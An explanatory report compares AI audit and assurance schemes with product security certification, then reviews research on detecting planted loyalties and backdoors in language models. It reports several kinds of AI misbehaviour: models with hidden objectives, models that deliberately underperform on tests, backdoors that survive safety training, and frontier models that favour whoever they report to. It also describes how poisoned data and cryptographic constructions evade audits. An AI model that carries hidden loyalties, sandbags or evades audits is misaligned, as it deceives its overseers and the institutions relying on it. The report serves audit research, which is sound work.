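Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had admitted some by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

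METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These rights are stronger than those of a Common Criteria laboratory, whose full report stays confidential.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needed approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

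Who pays for the evaluation also varies. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads its evaluation work, but is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's role also seems to conflict with the rules described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which reports that evaluators must be independent of Anthropic and would be disqualified by, for example, holding shares or receiving funding.

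OpenAI was less far along. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an evaluator who relies on staff interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

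### Graded assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Like the EALs of Common Criteria, these grade how much confidence an audit justifies, so a company could get a high-confidence finding that its safeguards are poor. The auditor also trusts the company less at higher levels. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and at AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

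| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | A model's answers, some of its written reasoning, limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of a model's internals, samples of training logs, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
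| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and their training data, any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers acknowledge that the cost estimates are rough. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's newer access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, but it excludes model architecture. That appears to rule out AAL-3, which allows the auditor to examine any system.

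The main difference between the proposal and product certification is that the proposal covers the whole company. It gives several reasons why a sound audit of one model can mislead. A company may run a riskier model internally, or change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly. Buyers of certified products had similar problems when certificates covered only part of a product or a single fixed version.

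Under the proposal, an audit finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held. For example, if a developer gave a chatbot the ability to run programs after the audit, the finding would be downgraded until somebody reviewed the change.

### The schemes side by side

The first table compares who controls each scheme and what comes out of it.

| Scheme | Who sets the requirements | Who chooses and pays the assessor | How long a finding lasts | What is published |
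|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Vendor, often within a protection profile | Vendor | One version, normally up to five years under EUCC | Certificate, security target, summary report |
| FIPS 140 | NIST | Vendor | One version, normally five years | Certificate, security policy |
| AI Act, self-assessment | EU law and European standards bodies | No outside assessor | Until a substantial modification | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses |
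| AI Act, notified body | EU law and European standards bodies | Provider | Up to four or five years | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Organisation | Normally three years | Usually only the certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law and the developer's framework | Developer | One year | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Auditor proposes its own methods | Assessed company may pay | No set period | Agency's criteria for auditors |
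| California AB 1405 | State rules for auditors, not for AI systems | No public payer named | No period in the legislative summary | Register of auditors |
| White House accord | Signatory companies | Company | No set period reported | Reports go to a board committee |
| Anthropic's evaluators | No common standard | Anthropic chooses, payment varies | Continuing access for METR | METR's findings, with limited redactions |
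| Assurance levels (proposal) | Laws, industry standards and company policies | Researchers seek alternatives to payment by the company | Until a material change | Summary or redacted report |

The second table compares what the assessor examines. It leaves out AB 1405 because that bill regulates the auditors, and OpenAI's evaluators because the company had not announced their terms by October.

| Scheme | Procedures and documents | Model behaviour | Weights or internals | Training data or records |
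|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notified body | Yes | If the provider's tests are inadequate | As a last resort | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Not required | Not required | Only as evidence of procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No clear duty to test | If necessary for the audit | If necessary for the audit |
| California SB 813 | Yes | Depends on the auditor's methods | Depends on the auditor's methods | Depends on the auditor's methods |
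| White House accord | Company's controls | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Architecture excluded | Can observe training |
| AAL-1 | Limited | Yes | Very limited | Company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Yes | Yes | Partial | Samples |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 and Illinois SB 315 examine procedures, as do those under the AI Act's notified-body route unless the assessor asks for more. METR's work at Anthropic and the proposed assurance levels combine reviews of procedures with tests of models. These schemes most resemble Common Criteria in who pays and who writes the claims. They resemble it less in what the assessor examines, because Common Criteria laboratories always test the product.

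### Audits, bank examiners or product tests?

People who design or promote AI assurance often compare it with practices other than security certification, such as financial auditing and bank examination. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, argued that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners answer to a regulator, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and sets their access.

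Brundage and colleagues take lessons from both financial auditing and product testing. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year, as evidence that demand for testing can create competent laboratories. But they reject one-off certificates for AI because models and their surroundings change so often. They also warn that financial auditors who depended on a few large clients missed major frauds, and they want research on having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for audits instead.

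Another objection is that AI test results may not carry over to new settings as FIPS results do. When a FIPS laboratory confirms that an encryption algorithm gives the right answers, the result should hold for the same code in another product. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative about a model outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. A certificate based on such tests would support a narrower claim than a FIPS algorithm validation does.

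The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacks objective standards. It warned that registering auditors without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. This is a strong objection to treating registration as proof of competence, but a register also lets people report misconduct and lets the state remove auditors. Brundage and colleagues agree that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are yet both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Illinois nevertheless requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, so auditors and regulators have about a year to work out what that means for AI models.

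## Could such a scheme find a loyalty planted in an AI model?

A scheme based on documents and fixed tests would probably miss a loyalty that affects a model's answers only in rare situations. Auditors who can also examine the training data or the model's internals have a better chance, but researchers have tried those methods mostly on small models with simple backdoors.

### What a planted loyalty is

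An AI model has a planted loyalty if somebody has secretly trained it to serve a particular person or group. An ordinary backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response, as when a certain phrase makes a coding model write insecure programs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a broader danger, a model that covertly advances one party's interests in varied ways while appearing to work normally. A model loyal to a government minister might answer tax questions well but omit damaging facts from any briefing about that minister.

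Governments have reason to care because they increasingly use these models. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite a figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI at least several times a week. They imagine a coding model that adds subtle flaws only to American government software, and a drone that works in every trial but fails to engage targets with a certain marking. They worry less about consistent political bias, because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about contested topics. They think the worst long-term threat is a model that schemes for an attacker without needing a trigger, though they thought current models were not yet capable of this.

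The person who plants the loyalty may run the company or the government office. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that secret loyalties to institutional leaders are a key risk factor for coups that use AI. A general who wants to seize power normally needs officers to obey him, and some may refuse, but software loyal to him would obey. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Product certification offers little help against such insiders because it relies heavily on the vendor's own documents.

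Outsiders can tamper with models too. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program is accurate on every sample the bank tries, but the company keeps a secret key. The key lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

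"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored program from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The weaker, "black-box" version assumes a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The program treats part of each application as a digital signature and changes its decision if the signature is valid, so finding a doctored application by testing would require forging a signature. If only one string of 128 bits were valid, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 3 × 10^29 of finding it. Even someone who had seen several doctored applications couldn't make another. But a tester who could read the program might notice the signature check.

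In the stronger, "white-box" version, the tester has the whole program and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version for two simple learning methods that start from random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but chooses the starting numbers to contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the tester would have to solve a hard problem, either about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding hidden structure in random data.

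This closely resembles Dual_EC, where whoever chose the constant Q could hold a secret that nobody could detect by looking at Q. The remedies are similar too. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, much as a designer can derive Q from a published text. But the bank is worse off in one respect, because it can't tell whether a secret exists at all. Cryptographers knew that a secret number linked Dual_EC's constants, and asked only whether anybody held it.

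These results do not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The white-box proofs cover simple classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and assume an attacker who tampers with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability. The definition also requires doctored inputs to be extremely rare among ordinary ones. A model that slanted every briefing about a minister would fail that requirement, because a tester could compare its briefings with those of a model without the backdoor.

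*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels in poisoned data, which mark each example as a trigger or not. Training on those examples has to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If the backdoor misses 4% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the copy will be wrong 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3% of the time. The attacker cannot use a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because the model could not learn it either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed.

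This helps mainly after an incident, because an auditor with an unfamiliar model rarely has a set of labelled triggers. The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover an insider who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

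In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied safety training. Lamerton and Roger's summary says that the backdoors could survive, and that training against provoked bad behaviour could hide them instead of removing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that later methods have had some success at removing backdoors without knowing what triggers them.

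In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly grew with model size, so the poisoned share of the training data shrank as the models got larger. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that to get 250 documents past a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply 250,000, or about 287 million tokens (word fragments). That is only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment.

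Planting a loyalty seems to take more data than planting a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's comparison model learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase perfectly from under 900 examples. The loyalty they planted, which depended on the user's views and on which politician would benefit, took about 60,000 examples and then appeared in only about 70% of the conversations where it should have. An outsider may therefore find it harder to plant a loyalty than data on simple backdoors suggest, although an insider with access to the later stages of training would have more control.

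### Questioning the model

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues gave four teams different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers. Three of the teams identified the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

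Lamerton and Roger tested whether questioning could find planted loyalties. They trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit one particular politician. In other conversations the models behaved normally. When a similar politician would benefit instead, the models gave this encouragement in at most one conversation in 100.

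Auditors used five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the first words of its reply. Some auditors knew only that a hidden objective might exist, some knew that it might be a loyalty, and some also knew the situation that triggered it. None of the three models' 1,350 responses under these conditions revealed the loyalty. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time, and most techniques still found nothing. Petri, a program that runs audit conversations automatically, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from clean ones.

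When Petri was given all the facts, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the smallest clean model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A laboratory that counted such answers as proof of a planted loyalty would have failed a clean model. Each percentage comes from only 20 conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the overlap between loyal and clean models is hard to dismiss.

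An auditor could test the model for loyalty to every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation. Testing 200 beneficiaries in 500 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations, and the search would work only if the right pair was on the list. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical without some way to narrow it.

Questioning worked better in *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours; one behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to disclose the behaviour and had another AI model investigate. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58% with its best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

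The chat results are better than Lamerton and Roger's partly because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. Of the examples described in detail, the closest to a loyalty was a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique, but it revealed nothing until they named the politician.

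The average success rate across all the tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the model, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of training to 22.2% for the hardest. The scoring was generous, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

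### Looking inside the model

In *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools, even though they should have an advantage. They helped the investigator on the easiest models but slightly hindered it on those with the strongest training against disclosure. One tool changed the internal activity and was meant to make answers more honest, but models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

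Other researchers have built scanners for the narrower task of finding backdoors. Models memorise some of their training text, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, lets a model generate text freely and looks for traces of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

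*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper didn't test the complete scanner, but its result suggests the scanner could miss a loyalty, because a loyalty's trigger is also more likely to be a kind of situation than a fixed phrase.

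*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a different detector, which examines how fine-tuning, a later round of training, has changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones. Those two had been trained in smaller steps than the clean models used to set the threshold. After a correction, the detector no longer flagged either of them and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The models were small, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean model. A laboratory assessing a frontier model might have no clean model with comparable training to use as a reference.

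Internal activity can also show when a backdoor is active. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't. Probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, have also detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, they ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built the probe without the trigger.

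Such a probe would be more useful for monitoring a model in service than for a single assessment, because it detects the bad behaviour only when a trigger sets it off. Rare triggers also make accuracy figures misleading. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one request in a million is triggered, a million requests will produce about 10,000 false alarms and one correct one.

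### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another AI model to rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. An auditor would need only one such conversation to start an investigation.

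But random sampling works poorly when few documents are poisoned. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including one. An attacker may also disguise the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2026 study, *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI filter could not pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

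### How far the comparison with products holds

Testing missed behaviour in OpenSSL's Dual_EC code and Taiwan's citizen cards that occurred only in use. A backdoor in an AI model can likewise stay inactive throughout an evaluation, and an attacker can design it to do so. The flaw hidden by OpenSSL's test mode, by contrast, was a mistake.

Like a certified product, an AI model can be changed after its assessment. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who replaces a model's weights with a poisoned version. They recommend signed checksums, short values calculated from all the weights, so that anyone can check that the model in service is the approved one. But the altered ScreenOS releases carried a genuine signature from Juniper. A checksum also can't reveal a loyalty planted before the assessment, and it is hard to use during training, when the weights change constantly.

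Flaws can also spread between models, as they did between smart cards that used the same Infineon library. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors this way.

The comparison is weakest for algorithm testing, which is what certification does best. A FIPS laboratory can check an encryption algorithm because the standard fixes the right answer for every input. There is no such standard for advice on a trade dispute, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) also found in experiments that eight frontier models tended to favour the interests of the person they reported to, even when told to be objective, and more so for a chief executive than for a board or an outside auditor. This tendency appeared without anyone planting it, so an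 auditor who finds favouritism must still work out whether it came from an attacker or from ordinary training.

AI models also have no source code that shows how they will behave. The intruders' new Q would have stood out in a comparison of two ScreenOS releases, whereas further training can change billions of numbers in a model, nearly all for legitimate reasons. This difference is easy to overstate, since readable code didn't make the ScreenOS counter error easy to find. An auditor with a model's weights can also run tests that few product laboratories can, such as recording the model's internal activity over thousands of conversations or switching off an internal feature to see what changes.

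### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | The model's answers, sometimes with control over how they begin | Found no narrow loyalty until auditors knew whom it served |
| Scanning for triggers | A copy of the model to run freely | Evidence only for models up to 14 billion parameters |
| Probing internal activity | Weights, with examples of contrasting behaviour | May notice a backdoor only when it is active |
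| Comparing weights | Weights before and after fine-tuning, clean reference models | False alarms when clean models' training differs |
| Reconstructing a trigger rule | Weights, training method, labelled triggers | Does not find an unknown backdoor |
| Monitoring training data | The training data | Misses scarce or disguised poison |
| Tracing changes | Signed records of weights, data and approvals | Cannot show that the first recorded version was clean |

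Banerjee and Aarne recommend both examining the weights and auditing the training data, and repeating the tests at each stage of training. To make this possible, the developer has to keep intermediate versions of the model and a record of where the data came from. An assessor who arrives after training can't recreate these, so a scheme would have to tell the developer to keep them before training starts.
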